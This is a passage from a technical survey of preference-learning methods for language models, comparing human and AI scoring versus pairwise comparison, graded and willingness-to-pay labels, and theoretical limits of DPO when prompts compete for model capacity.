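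The swaps were a mild test because they left the labels intact, so RDPO still pushed towards the preferred response, only more weakly. For a pair with a score gap of one point, swapping the scores reduces the initial push from 0.73 to 0.27 with $\beta_1=1/10$, and from 0.98 to 0.02 with $\beta_1=1/40$. When a developer computes the labels from the scores, an error large enough to reverse the scores also reverses the label, and RDPO then pushes towards the wrong response.

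In the last test, on Mistral, half of the training pairs had their ratings removed, and ML-RDPO still did better than DPO. A developer who finds ratings expensive could therefore collect comparisons for the whole dataset and ratings for only part of it.

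## When people compare more reliably than they score

The guarantees for ratings depend on how accurate the ratings are. When people supply the labels, the labels' accuracy depends partly on whether the developer asks for scores or comparisons. Binary comparisons could therefore work better than scores, even though each comparison records less information.

### The data-processing argument

By the data processing inequality, a standard theorem of information theory, a label computed from a pair of scores cannot carry more information than the scores. This seems to imply that a developer should always collect scores and convert them into pairs later if DPO needs them.

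The theorem covers only labels computed from the scores. Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014), in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, argue that people comparing two things don't first score each one and subtract, so the errors they make when comparing can differ from those they make when scoring.

For example, suppose an annotator's impression of each response has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. Turning the impression into a number adds another error with a standard deviation of 1.5, because the annotator is stricter on some days than others and isn't sure what a 7 means. If the true qualities differ by 2, the two scores come out in the right order 78% of the time. An annotator who compares the impressions directly avoids the second error and is right 92% of the time.

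### Seven crowdsourcing tasks

Shah and colleagues tested this on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. They gave each of seven tasks to 100 people and randomly assigned each person to a scoring version or a comparison version. In one task, the scoring group estimated the ages of people in photographs, and the comparison group picked the older of two people. The researchers then converted the scores into comparisons by checking which of two consecutive answers was higher, counting a tie as half an error. Two tasks, rating advertising taglines and search results, had no correct answers, so the error for these is how often people disagreed with each other.

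The table gives the figures from the later version by Shah and colleagues, which revised several of the originals.

| Task | Error when comparing | Error when scoring | Median time comparing | Median time scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Areas of circles | 6% | 17% | 98 s | 181 s |
| Ages from photographs | 13% | 17% | 31 s | 70 s |
| Distances between cities | 17% | 20% | 84 s | 144 s |
| Spelling mistakes | 40% | 42% | 316 s | 525 s |
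| Pitch of sounds | 20% | 29% | 66 s | 134 s |
| Taglines | 44% | 42% | 251 s | 342 s |
| Search results | 31% | 35% | 105 s | 185 s |

Comparing produced fewer errors on six of the seven tasks and took less time on all of them. The advantage was large only for circles and sounds. The 2014 paper reported a far wider difference for distances, with errors of 17% for comparing and 46% for scoring, and times of 84 and 305 seconds. The revised difference of three points could easily be chance, since its standard error is nearly three points if about 50 people each compared eight pairs of distances. Taglines, the closest of these tasks to judging a chatbot's writing, were the only one where scoring produced slightly fewer errors.

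The times are for a whole task, which makes comparing look faster than it is. The age task had ten photographs, and scoring each one took about seven seconds. If the comparison version split them into five pairs, each comparison took about six seconds, which is close to the time for one score and about half the time for scoring both photographs. The researchers paid 20 cents per task in either format, so comparing saved the workers time without saving the researchers money.

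Other evidence on human judges is also mixed. *Benchmarking LLM-based Relevance Judgment Methods* (2025) cites several studies of search results in which assessors agreed more when they compared documents. But human scores can be very consistent. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), nine people rated chatbot responses, and the average correlation between two raters was 0.97. (Correlations this high are easier to reach when the responses vary widely in quality.)

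### What the theory can decide

Even if people make fewer errors when comparing than when scoring, comparisons won't necessarily give a better final estimate, because scores can also show how large a difference is. In Shah and colleagues' theorem, the worst-case error scales the same way in both formats, so the choice between them depends on how noisy each one is. The theorem doesn't establish how much less noisy comparisons must be to give the better estimate.

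Take $d$ items with qualities between $-B$ and $B$. Let $\sigma_c^2$ be the noise variance of a score and $\sigma^2$ that of a comparison, and let $n$ be the number of judgments. The worst-case squared error per item is $d\sigma_c^2/n$ with scores. With comparisons spread evenly over all pairs, the 2014 paper proves only that it lies between

$$0.0008\,\kappa\,\frac{d\sigma^2}{n}\quad\text{and}\quad\frac{5}{\kappa^2}\,\frac{d\sigma^2}{n},\qquad \kappa=\Phi\!\left(\tfrac{2B}{\sigma}\right)\left(1-\Phi\!\left(\tfrac{2B}{\sigma}\right)\right).$$

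When $B=\sigma$, $\kappa$ is 0.022. The theorem then supports using comparisons if the standard deviation of a score's noise is more than 100 times that of a comparison's, and scores if it is less than 0.4% of the comparison's. Every realistic case lies in between. The later version does not determine the exact boundary. Lee and Courtade have since improved the lower bounds in *Minimax Bounds for Generalized Pairwise Comparisons*.

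For a large set of items that are close in quality, Fisher information gives a squared error per item of about $\pi d\sigma^2/(4n)$ with many comparisons. Comparisons are therefore more accurate than scores if $\sigma^2$ is below $1.27\,\sigma_c^2$. The difference between two scores has a noise variance of $2\sigma_c^2$, so a comparison must have less than 64% of that variance to be worth more than a score. The requirement is stricter when qualities are further apart.

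Shah and colleagues also compared the accuracy of the final estimates. For three tasks, they repeatedly drew five people from each format and estimated the true values from their answers. For spelling, the squared errors were almost equal, at 0.358 for comparisons and 0.350 for scores. For sounds, they were 0.444 and 0.508, a difference within the uncertainty. Comparisons were clearly more accurate only for distances, with an error of 0.168 versus 0.330 for scores.

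That win is questionable. In the same test, the distance ranking estimated from scores had a Kendall's tau of 0.085, so about 46% of pairs were in the wrong order. This matches the original 46% error rate for distance scores but not the revised 20%. The later version changed the error rate but kept the estimates, so the estimates may be based on the faulty figures. Comparisons recovered the order better on the other two tasks, with a tau of 0.28 against 0.13 for spelling and 0.51 against 0.30 for sounds. These results support using comparisons to learn which item is better, but give little support for using them to learn by how much.

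### Rating and comparing the same responses

*HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) introduced the first public dataset with both human ratings and human preferences for the same chatbot responses. Annotators rated each of two responses to a prompt from 1 to 5 on helpfulness and other qualities. They then said which response was better, and whether it was slightly better, better or much better. They could not declare a tie, but they could reject both responses as invalid. For most pairs, at least three people gave usable answers.

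The preferences correlated at 0.90 with differences in helpfulness ratings. The same people gave the preferences and ratings in one sitting, so some of this agreement may come from a wish to be consistent. People still consistently preferred one response in 45.5% of pairs with equal helpfulness ratings. The researchers conclude that comparisons can distinguish responses that a five-point scale can't.

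Chance could produce much of that 45.5%, because the team kept only the three most similar judgments for each pair and averaged them. If annotators had no real preference and picked at random between the two "slightly better" options, those three judgments would all agree 25% of the time with three annotators, 62.5% with four and always with five. This kind of selection can also inflate the agreement statistics. Weighted kappa, which is 1 when annotators agree perfectly, was 0.49 for the raw preferences and 0.88 after the team removed outlying judgments and pairs without a clear winner.

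Training reward models on the data is a better test. The team trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model either to predict the helpfulness ratings ("regression") or on the preferences, and measured how often each version picked the better response on RewardBench, a benchmark of 2,985 pairs.

| Training method | RewardBench |
|---|---|
| Regression on helpfulness ratings | 93.0 |
| Bradley-Terry, order only | 91.5 |
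| Bradley-Terry, strength as a margin | 91.5 |
| Bradley-Terry, loss multiplied by strength | 92.7 |
| Regression first, then order only | 92.7 |
| Regression first, then loss multiplied by strength | 93.7 |

Binary comparisons did worst, scoring 1.5 points below ratings. Multiplying each pair's loss by its preference strength (1, 2 or 3) raised the score to 92.7, close to the 93.0 from ratings. Sampling error on a benchmark of this size is about half a point, so the 1.5-point deficit is probably real, but 92.7 and 93.0 are indistinguishable. Combining ratings and comparisons scored 0.7 points above ratings alone, which is suggestive and fits the team's view that the two contain different information.

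In early experiments, the team also converted ratings into preferences, as most builders of DPO datasets do, and found the results "comparatively lackluster" for training Bradley-Terry models. This is the study's closest thing to a test of the data-processing argument on chatbot responses, but the team gives no figures for it.

The strength labels made little difference to DPO itself. On length-controlled AlpacaEval 2, ordinary DPO scored 40.4, DPO with a margin 41.1, and DPO with the loss multiplied by strength 41.0, each with a standard error of about 1.7. On Arena Hard, all three scored between 52.6 and 52.9.

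### Graded comparisons

Annotators can compare two responses side by side and also say how much better one is, which gives some information about the size of the gap. But a grade such as "slightly better" has no obvious numerical value, and the margins and weights in the table above are guesses. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses ordinal regression, a statistical method for ordered categories, to learn the values from the data.

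Their model assumes that an annotator perceives the reward gap $D$ plus logistic noise and reports the grade whose range contains the result. If a grade covers the range from $a$ to $b$, its probability is

$$P(\text{grade})=\sigma(b-D)-\sigma(a-D).$$

The boundaries between grades are called thresholds. With thresholds at ±0.5, ±1.5 and ±3, where the negative ones are for grades that favor the other response, an annotator judging a pair with a true gap of 2 answers "much better" 27% of the time, "better" 35%, "slightly better" 20% and "about equal" 11%. The annotator prefers the wrong response in the remaining 8%. Training fits the thresholds and the reward model together to maximize the probability of the observed grades.

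For a middle grade, the loss is lowest when the model's gap $h$ is halfway between the grade's two thresholds. In this example, "slightly better" therefore pulls the gap toward 1, much as the gap-matching losses do. The top grade has no upper threshold, so its loss becomes $-\log\sigma(h-3)$, which is the offset loss of Amini and colleagues with the offset learned from the data.

Graded labels help most when the gap is large, because binary labels carry little information there. With these thresholds, the Fisher information at a gap of zero is 0.32 for a graded label and 0.25 for a binary one. At a gap of 3, it is 0.28 and 0.045. These figures assume that all annotators use the same thresholds and that the developer knows them.

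The method still depends on noise to determine the scale. Afsharrad and colleagues prove that if a model puts every example in the right range, multiplying all its rewards and thresholds by the same number above 1 lowers the loss, so they penalize large thresholds.

Tests on HelpSteer2 and its successor HelpSteer3 compared the method with losses that use fixed margins, weights or soft labels, using three models of 7 or 8 billion parameters. The version with symmetric thresholds had the highest overall score in seven of twelve comparisons across two benchmarks. Llama trained on HelpSteer2 averaged 84.3% on RewardBench with this version, against 80.2% with the best alternative, but Zephyr trained on the same data scored 76.8%, against 80.7% with soft labels. These results are too uneven to show that learned thresholds are generally better than well-chosen fixed values.

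The comparison with plain Bradley-Terry training is better evidence on whether grades are worth collecting. With Llama, the ordinal model made 282 errors on RewardBench and the plain model made 433. The ordinal model's average error was also 87% smaller in reward units, but that figure is hard to interpret because the two models can use different reward scales and the ordinal method penalises large thresholds. On 448 held-out pairs, the ordinal model predicted the exact grade 30% of the time and came within one grade 73% of the time. Fitting thresholds to an already trained reward model achieved at best 16% exact and 49% within one grade.

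The method also tolerates annotators who misuse the scale. When the researchers shifted every label by one grade, the RewardBench average stayed between 80.8% and 84.6%. They outline a DPO version but test only reward models.

### Whether AI judges are steadier when scoring

The argument about human judgment doesn't automatically extend to AI judges, which now label most of the data used for DPO. A model's scores can conflict with its own comparisons. *TrustJudge* (Wang, Song et al., 2025) found conflicts in 23% of pairs when Llama 3.1 70B judged responses on a five-point scale. That figure includes pairs where both responses got the same score but one won the comparison, so part of it reflects the coarse scale. Using a 100-point scale and averaging the possible scores, weighted by the probability the judge gave each one, reduced conflicts to 15%.

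Comparisons by AI judges also contradict each other. In the same study, 15% of the sets of responses contained a contradiction, such as A beating B, B beating C and C beating A. Most of these contradictions involved ties. Combining the judge's probabilities from both presentation orders, or using its confidence to break ties, cut the figure to 4%.

In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) tested how easily style misleads an LLM judge. They rewrote the losing response in each pair to sound more assertive, elaborate or flattering, while keeping its factual content the same. Across four Llama and Qwen judges, the rewrites reversed 35% of direct comparisons but only 9% of the preferences implied by scores.

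Scores may be stable partly because they are insensitive. When two responses followed formatting instructions equally well, scoring produced ties in 85% to 93% of cases, compared with 2% to 7% for direct comparison. A judge that gave every response the same score would also be unaffected by an assertive tone. Tripathi and colleagues partly address this concern with a test in which the assertive response broke one or more instructions. Comparisons became much less accurate, while scores still identified the better response. A developer who builds DPO pairs from direct comparisons therefore risks training the model to sound confident, and collecting more labels from the same judge would repeat the error.

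Insensitivity did matter in *Evaluating LLMs as Judges of Counterspeech Quality Against Online Hate Speech* (2026), where many judges gave every reply the same score, which implied a tie for every pair. Overall, neither scoring nor comparing agreed significantly better with human labels. But when scores varied, they could be clearly better than comparisons. On one measure of coherence, Qwen 2.5 72B's agreement with humans was 0.35 when scoring and 0.25 when comparing, where zero is chance.

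*Who can we trust?* (2026) takes the opposite view, citing earlier studies in which comparisons were more stable than scores and closer to human judgment. The results seem to depend on the judge, the task and the scale.

Presentation order still affects stronger judges. *Can LLMs Replace Human Evaluators?* (2025) found that on software tasks, swapping the order of two responses often changed the verdict, and the best judges were right only about 65% of the time on code translation. *Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026) repeated the swap test with newer models judging research ideas. On novelty, feasibility and expected effectiveness, the verdict stayed the same at least 89% of the time for GPT-5.6 Sol and at least 80% for Claude Opus 4.8. On significance and clarity, Claude's verdict stayed the same only 72% to 76% of the time.

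Order effects also increase the number of queries, because a careful developer asks for each comparison twice, once in each order. Comparing every pair among four responses then takes twelve queries instead of six. Methods that choose pairs selectively need fewer comparisons for long lists. *Benchmarking LLM-based Relevance Judgment Methods* uses one that needs fewer than seven comparisons per document.

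### A worked labelling budget

A developer with ten hours of annotation time wants to know how much better one model's responses are than another's. We assume the true gap is the same on every prompt to keep the calculation simple. Reading two responses and choosing one takes 60 seconds, or 65 if the annotator also gives a grade. Scoring one response takes 40 seconds, so scoring a pair takes 80. Choosing and scoring for the same pair takes 90 seconds, because the annotator reads each response only once.

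The table gives the standard error of the estimated gap on the Bradley-Terry scale, calculated from the Fisher information as before. "Noise" is the standard deviation of a single score on that scale. The graded row uses the thresholds from the earlier example. The last row assumes that errors in scoring and comparing are independent, which is optimistic when one person does both.

| Format | Pairs labelled | True gap 0 | True gap 1 | True gap 3 |
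|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binary comparison | 600 | 0.082 | 0.092 | 0.192 |
| Two scores, noise 1 | 450 | 0.067 | 0.067 | 0.067 |
| Two scores, noise 2 | 450 | 0.133 | 0.133 | 0.133 |
| Graded comparison | 554 | 0.075 | 0.075 | 0.080 |
| Comparison and two scores, noise 2 | 400 | 0.082 | 0.088 | 0.121 |

Accurate scores perform best at every gap. When scores have a noise of 2, binary comparisons are better at gaps of 0 and 1, but scores are better at a gap of 3. Graded comparisons perform well throughout, if five extra seconds is enough time to choose a grade and annotators use the grades consistently.

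The Mechanical Turk results suggest how much noise is realistic. If all pairs within a task were equally far apart, the error rates would imply a noise of about 1.5 for distances and about 2.1 for circles. At these times per label, comparisons beat scores up to a gap of about 1.2 with the distance noise and about 2.3 with the circle noise. Developers should therefore collect comparisons if most of their pairs are close in quality, and scores or grades if they pair strong responses with weak ones.

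The calculation ignores consistent biases in the scores, such as a preference for long responses, which comparisons may share.

Shah and colleagues recommend first measuring the noise by collecting both kinds of label on a few examples with known answers. A small pilot can detect a difference as large as the one for circles, 6% against 17%. Distinguishing 17% from 20%, the difference for distances, takes over 1,300 pairs in each format, and collecting them at these labeling times would take longer than the ten-hour budget allows.

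## Why the size of a preference matters across prompts

The standard errors in that labelling budget shrink as annotators label more pairs, but some other errors don't. Suppose a model can either stop giving dangerous medical advice on one prompt or stop misspelling a word on another, but lacks the capacity to do both. The dataset records each correction as one win, so the developer couldn't work out which to choose even with a million more labels of the same kind.

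### The impossibility theorem

*Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (Whitfill and Slocum, 2025) illustrates the problem with two models. Model A fixes a critical medical error, a gain of 100 units, while Model B improves two other answers by 0.2 units each. Model B is ahead by two to one on wins, but Model A is ahead by 100 to 0.4 on total gain.

They prove that no algorithm that learns only from binary comparisons can always find the best model available. The proof uses two models and two prompts:

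1. Model 1 answers the first prompt better, Model 2 answers the second prompt better, and they are otherwise identical. The developer has to pick one of them.
2. Imagine two possible developers who agree on which response to each prompt is better. One cares more about the first prompt and prefers Model 1. The other cares more about the second and prefers Model 2.
3. The labels record only which response is better, so both developers produce the same dataset.
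4. An algorithm that receives the same dataset returns the same model, which is the wrong one for one of the developers.

This is an identification problem, which means that two different answers fit the data equally well no matter how many labels there are.

A companion theorem states what the labels would have to reveal. Two reward functions rank all models the same way exactly when

$$r_1(x,y)=a\,r_2(x,y)+b(x),\qquad a>0.$$

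The constant $b(x)$ can differ between prompts, which is why DPO can ignore the partition function. The scale $a$ has to be the same for every prompt, but binary labels don't determine how one prompt's scale compares with another's.

### When prompts compete

The theorem does not apply if a model can improve on each prompt independently. The best model then gives the best response to every prompt, and ranking the responses to each prompt is enough to identify that model.

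Prompts compete because the model's capacity is limited and because the KL penalty acts like a shared limit on the model's total departure from the reference policy. Suppose two prompts each have two responses that are equally likely under the reference policy, with reward gaps of 4 and 0.4. With $\beta=1$, the optimal policy gives the better response a probability of 98% on the first prompt and 60% on the second, which raises the total reward by 1.97. A policy that divides the same total KL divergence equally between the prompts reaches 87% on both and raises the total reward by only 1.64. Even a model with unlimited capacity therefore loses 17% of the possible gain if it treats the two prompts alike.

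Whitfill and Slocum tracked 100 validation examples during a DPO run to show that real training involves such trade-offs. By the end, the average loss had fallen, but the loss on 27% of the examples had risen. This is weak evidence, since held-out examples can also get worse because of noisy labels or poor generalisation. Repeating the run with a larger model would help separate these causes, because extra capacity should reduce real trade-offs.

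Zhao, Dai and Awasthi estimate how large the loss can be in *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training* (2025). They assume that preference training only decides which of a model's existing skills, or "circuits", to use on each prompt, and that the model can't tell some prompts apart. They prove that for any such model and any algorithm, some reward function leads to a poor result even with unlimited, noiseless comparisons. The best achievable average reward exceeds the average reward obtained by a factor that grows at least as fast as the square root of the number of circuits.

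The table gives rewards that fit the pattern of their simplest example, in which the model must use one strategy for all three prompts.

| | Strategy A | Strategy B | Strategy C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Prompt 2 | 1 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Prompt 3 | 0 | 1 | 0.9 |
| Total reward | 2 | 1 | 2.7 |
| Comparisons won | 4 | 2 | 3 |

Strategy C isn't the best on any prompt, but it has the highest total. Standard reward modelling on these comparisons would rank the strategies by how many they win and choose A. Zhao and colleagues compare C to a careful reasoning style with frequent double-checking, which is unnecessary on most problems but valuable on a few. The theorem describes the worst case, so a developer can't use it to estimate how much is lost on a typical dataset.

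In theory, their remedy limits the loss to a constant factor by adding a number of scores that grows only with the squared logarithm of the number of circuits.

### Whether vote splits reveal importance

The impossibility proof assumes that any noise in the labels is uninformative. If labels follow the Bradley-Terry model, the third step fails, because a developer who cares more about a prompt has a larger reward gap there, which produces a more lopsided split of votes. The theorem's practical importance therefore depends on whether disagreement between annotators reflects how much the difference between two responses matters.

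Whitfill and Slocum's best argument against this is that votes can split the same way when the stakes are very different. Nearly everyone prefers a response without an obvious spelling mistake, and nearly everyone prefers accurate medical advice to dangerous advice. Xing's model of limited attention suggests that the votes could even be misleading, because a subtle medical error that many annotators overlook will produce a closer vote than a typo that everyone sees.

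Zhao and colleagues add that a developer would need to know in advance how noise relates to the strength of a preference, and can't check this from the labels. They also analyse a version of the Bradley-Terry model in which a response with utility $u_1$ beats one with utility $u_2$ with probability $u_1/(u_1+u_2)$. Multiplying every utility on a prompt by 100 leaves this probability unchanged, so the votes contain no information about how much the prompt matters. *MixDPO* (2026) similarly criticises DPO and its common variants for assuming that votes are equally sensitive to reward gaps for every prompt and annotator.

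Whitfill and Slocum's other arguments are less convincing. They note that most datasets have only one comparison per pair, so that pair's vote split can't be estimated directly. But a model can also learn about the pair's reward gap from labels on other pairs. They also find that the preference strengths people report have a more peaked distribution than the logistic, with thinner tails, and take this as evidence against Bradley-Terry. But Bradley-Terry assumes logistic noise in repeated judgments of the *same* pair, and makes no assumption about how reward gaps vary from one pair to another.

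Even perfect Bradley-Terry labels would not make DPO trade off prompts correctly. Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee prove in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) that when a model can't represent the true rewards, DPO minimises its errors in win probability, weighted by how often each pair appears in the data. In their example, three responses have rewards of 2, 3 and 1 and start out equally likely. The model has one adjustable parameter, which can make the first response more likely only by making the second less likely. If most comparisons are between the first and third responses, DPO makes the first more likely. With $\beta=10$, this lowers the average reward from 2 to 1.97, even though the labels are unlimited and correct.

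Win probabilities also compress large gaps. The next table uses the gaps from Whitfill and Slocum's medical example to show the size of each loss's gradient at the first training step. The last column gives how many small improvements balance the large one when they compete for the same parameter.

| Loss and labels | Push for a gap of 100 | Push for a gap of 0.2 | Small improvements that balance the large one |
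|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, sign labels | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| DPO, many Bradley-Terry labels | 0.5 | 0.05 | 10 |
| Squared loss on the gap | 100 | 0.2 | 500 |

The correct number is 500. DPO with Bradley-Terry labels does better than DPO with sign labels, but its push can't exceed 0.5, however important a pair is. This is a reason to prefer the squared loss, even though it did worse than the KL loss in NVIDIA's comparison. NVIDIA mostly reported win rates, which count every prompt equally and so don't measure the benefit of concentrating on the prompts that matter most.

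### Willingness-to-pay labels

Whitfill and Slocum measure importance directly, using a method from economics. They show a labeller two responses and ask for the most the labeller would be willing to pay to get the better one instead of the worse one. Sums of money can be added in a way that ratings can't. An improvement worth \$5 is worth as much as five improvements of \$1, but a response rated 5 isn't five times as good as one rated 1.

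Five labellers gave more than 25,000 such judgments on responses from Chatbot Arena and an Anthropic dataset. The labellers reported that each judgment took about 6% to 10% longer than a plain comparison. One labeller valued a full answer about data structures at 6.34 over a response that was only a spreadsheet error message. Another valued a slightly more formal and informative explanation of the nuclear family at 0.13. Some judgments are in units of a reference improvement instead of dollars, and the researchers divided each labeller's values by their standard deviation to make them comparable.

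Their training method, cardinal DPO, minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{CDPO}}=(h-w)^2,$$

where $h$ is the implicit gap, as before, and $w$ is the stated payment. REBEL's regression has the same form, but in REBEL a reward model supplies the gap.

Whitfill and Slocum prove that unlimited data on what people would pay for improvements solve the identification problem for reinforcement learning. If the value of an improvement is proportional to what people would pay for it, fitting a reward model to the payments and maximising the average reward gives the best available model.

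Cardinal DPO has a weaker guarantee because it reaches the same solution only under the assumptions of DPO's derivation, which include a model flexible enough to represent the optimal policy. A model with limited capacity may not satisfy this condition, and that is the main case the payments are meant to help with. In Gopalan and colleagues' example, cardinal DPO with exact gaps would also raise the probability of the wrong response, because the most common pair dominates its loss too. It should still handle many trade-offs better than DPO, for the reason in the last row of the table above.

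They also checked whether the payments contain information that binary labels lack. On held-out pairs, cardinal DPO's implicit reward gaps predicted the payments with 56% less squared error than DPO's did. However, cardinal DPO is trained to minimize this error, while DPO doesn't use the payments at all, so part of the improvement may come from learning the scale of the payments.

### Three experiments

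The first experiment tests the theorem's central claim using two models that differ on only three prompts. Training adjusts a single number that sets the mixture between them. Labellers compared and priced the responses to each prompt, then said which model they preferred overall. Across 401 cases, cardinal DPO put more weight on a model the labeller preferred or liked equally 90.27% of the time, compared with 83.29% for DPO.

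The methods disagreed in 48 cases. Cardinal DPO was right in 91.67% of these and DPO in 33.33%. The percentages add up to more than 100% because either choice counts as correct when the labeller is indifferent. They imply 12 such ties, 32 cases where only cardinal DPO was right, and 4 where only DPO was right.

This is good evidence that people can state payments precisely enough to be useful. But the labellers who set the prices also chose between the models, and some may have chosen by adding up their own prices. Whitfill and Slocum also selected this design after piloting several.

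DPO's 83% is about what we would expect from counting wins. If the three gaps were independent draws from a normal distribution centred on zero, the model with more wins would also have the higher total 84% of the time. With many prompts, this falls to about 79%. Counting wins would do worse if a few prompts mattered far more than the rest, as in the medical example. However, the payment data have thin tails, which suggests such prompts were rare in this dataset.

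In the second experiment, Whitfill and Slocum used a reward model instead of people to score pairs of UltraFeedback responses, then trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model with Zephyr's recipe. Cardinal DPO used the difference between the two scores, while DPO used only which response scored higher. When the same reward model scored new responses, cardinal DPO's improvement over the starting model was 50% larger than DPO's. Cardinal DPO also scored higher after 2,000 training steps than DPO did after more than 14,000. Each step used four new pairs, so cardinal DPO had trained on about 8,000 pairs and DPO on about 56,000.

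A sevenfold saving in data is the largest gain from using scores in any of these experiments, but the test favoured cardinal DPO. It used sign labels, when labels sampled from the Bradley-Terry model would have been fairer, and it evaluated responses with the same reward model that had supplied cardinal DPO's training targets. NVIDIA's experiment also used sign labels and the same reward model for training and evaluation, yet DPO clearly beat the squared loss there. Early stopping may have protected DPO in that experiment, but the models, data and measures of success also differed, so the cause of the disagreement is unclear.

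The simulation supports the proposed explanation for the gain. On 1,000 validation pairs, the two methods ranked responses about equally well when the score gap was small, but cardinal DPO did better when the gap was medium or large.

The third experiment used the real payment labels with the same training recipe. Claude 3.7 Sonnet assigned the "importance" ratings in the table and judged whether each preferred response was better in substance or only in style.

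| Measure | DPO | Cardinal DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Ranks the preferred response higher | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| Same, weighted by payment | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| Same, weighted by importance | 46.0% | 49.0% |
| Same, differences of substance | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| Same, differences of style | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| Arena-Hard win rate | 3.8% | 5.9% |

The pattern fits the theory, since Cardinal DPO gets no more pairs right overall but does better on the important ones and worse on style. Both models rank pairs barely better than random guessing, though this may partly reflect the labels, since labellers agreed with each other only about 67% of the time on a separate set of examples. The style percentages match 6 and 5 correct answers out of 9, so that difference could come from very few examples. Arena-Hard has 500 prompts, so the rise from 3.8% to 5.9% amounts to about ten more wins, which could be chance.

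The results also depend heavily on $\beta$. At $\beta = 0.01$, cardinal DPO's unweighted accuracy was 65% and DPO's was 50%. At $\beta = 0.25$, both scored 34%, well below chance. Cardinal DPO had higher payment-weighted accuracy at all three settings, but accuracy this unstable suggests a small evaluation set or unreliable training. On tests of knowledge and reasoning, the two methods differed by less than half a percentage point.

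The payments were hypothetical, so people may have overstated them. Overstating every sum by the same factor wouldn't change which model is best. Exaggerating more for some kinds of improvement than for others could change it, and people might do this if, for example, paying for safety sounds responsible.

### Other ways to learn the strength of a preference

The theorem covers comparisons between responses to the same prompt, but annotators can also compare preferences *across* prompts, so a developer may not need money or scores to capture the size of a preference. In the two-prompt proof, asking which of the two improvements matters more would distinguish the two developers.

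*Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* tests this kind of label on 5,000 UltraFeedback pairs. GPT-4.1 made about two judgments for every pair. A 3-billion-parameter Llama model trained with these judgments beat ordinary DPO on 62.2% of prompts, according to a separate reward model. DPO with UltraFeedback's score differences as offsets beat ordinary DPO on 56.9%. On length-controlled AlpacaEval 2, the two methods scored 11.1% and 10.4%, too close to rank, but both beat ordinary DPO's 7.7%. The extra judgments therefore did at least as well as the scores, although they agreed with the order of the score differences only 75.4% of the time.

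The same study contains evidence that ranking more pairs correctly can produce a worse model. A model trained on comparisons sampled to emphasize weak preferences ranked 80% of test pairs correctly, compared with 71% for a model trained on randomly sampled comparisons. But its win rate against DPO was lower, at 57.8% compared with 62.4%. It was more accurate than the random-sampling model on weak preferences but less accurate on strong ones.

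Graded comparisons also contain some of this information, but only if "much better" means the same thing for a medical question as for a poem request. Afsharrad and colleagues fit a single set of thresholds to such grades for all prompts.

Response times cost even less to collect, since people tend to choose faster when their preference is strong. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) ranks comparisons by speed within groups, such as all the comparisons by one annotator, and trains a reward model to assign larger gaps to the faster ones. In simulations, this matched ordinary Bradley-Terry training with 61% to 83% of the data. *Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025) shows that for linear rewards, the estimation error grows exponentially with the size of the true parameters when only choices are used, but only linearly when response times are added. But speed may have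 the same weakness as vote splits, because an annotator can spot a typo in a second and take a minute to notice a dangerous dose. Standard preference datasets don't record response times yet, as *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) points out.

A similar loss occurs when the trade-off is between people instead of prompts. Whitfill and Slocum avoid this question by assuming that only the developer's preferences count. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) explains that one comparison per annotator can't distinguish an indifferent population from one split evenly between strong opposing views. Under mild conditions, two comparisons per annotator are enough to identify the mix of preferences. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) shows that with diverse users, DPO can in the worst case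 reach only a small fraction of the best possible average utility.

Developers who find human payment labels too expensive might ask a language model for payment labels instead. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, tested six models on flights, apartments and hotels. They asked each model for the most a described user would pay for each item and, separately, for the price change that would make the user indifferent between two offers. The answers often conflicted, and no single set of values could explain them. The study covered purchases, not chatbot responses, but developers can run the same check on a model's payment labels before training on them.

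## What is lost when the absolute quality of responses is dropped

Payments, graded comparisons and response times all measure how much better one response is than another, but not the reward level of either. That level matters only relative to the other responses a model could write, but a dataset contains very few of those.

### The threshold for raising a response

Rearranging the formula for the optimal policy gives

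$$\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)}=r(x,y)-\beta\log Z(x).$$

The optimal policy therefore raises a response's probability if its reward is above $\beta\log Z(x)$ and lowers it if the reward is below. Adding a constant to all the rewards moves this threshold by the same amount, so the policy stays the same.

Suppose a prompt has four possible responses, two good and two bad, and let $\beta=1$. The partition function is then 8.96 and the threshold is 2.19.

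| Response | Reward | Reference probability | Optimal probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 0.100 | 0.610 |
| B | 3 | 0.100 | 0.224 |
| C | 1 | 0.400 | 0.121 |
| D | 0 | 0.400 | 0.045 |

Response A's reward is 1 higher than B's, and C's is 1 higher than D's, so any loss that uses only preference labels or reward gaps treats the two pairs the same way. But the optimal policy raises the probabilities of both A and B and lowers those of both C and D.

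If the dataset contains only the comparison of A with B, a policy that gives them probabilities of 0.05 and 0.018 has the same DPO loss as the optimal policy, because the ratio between them is the same. If C and D share the remaining 93% equally, the average reward is 0.72, worse than the reference policy's 1.1. *Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2025) calls this problem likelihood underdetermination. Shifting both log probabilities by the same constant leaves the loss unchanged, and once the ratio is large enough, the loss does almost nothing to raise the probabilities again.

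In this small world, an accurate comparison of B with C would solve the problem by linking the two pairs. This would fix the ratios between all the probabilities, and because the probabilities must add up to one, the ratios would determine each of them. With a real language model, the labelled responses are a tiny fraction of all possible texts, so the requirement that all probabilities add up to one hardly constrains theirs.

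### Likelihood displacement

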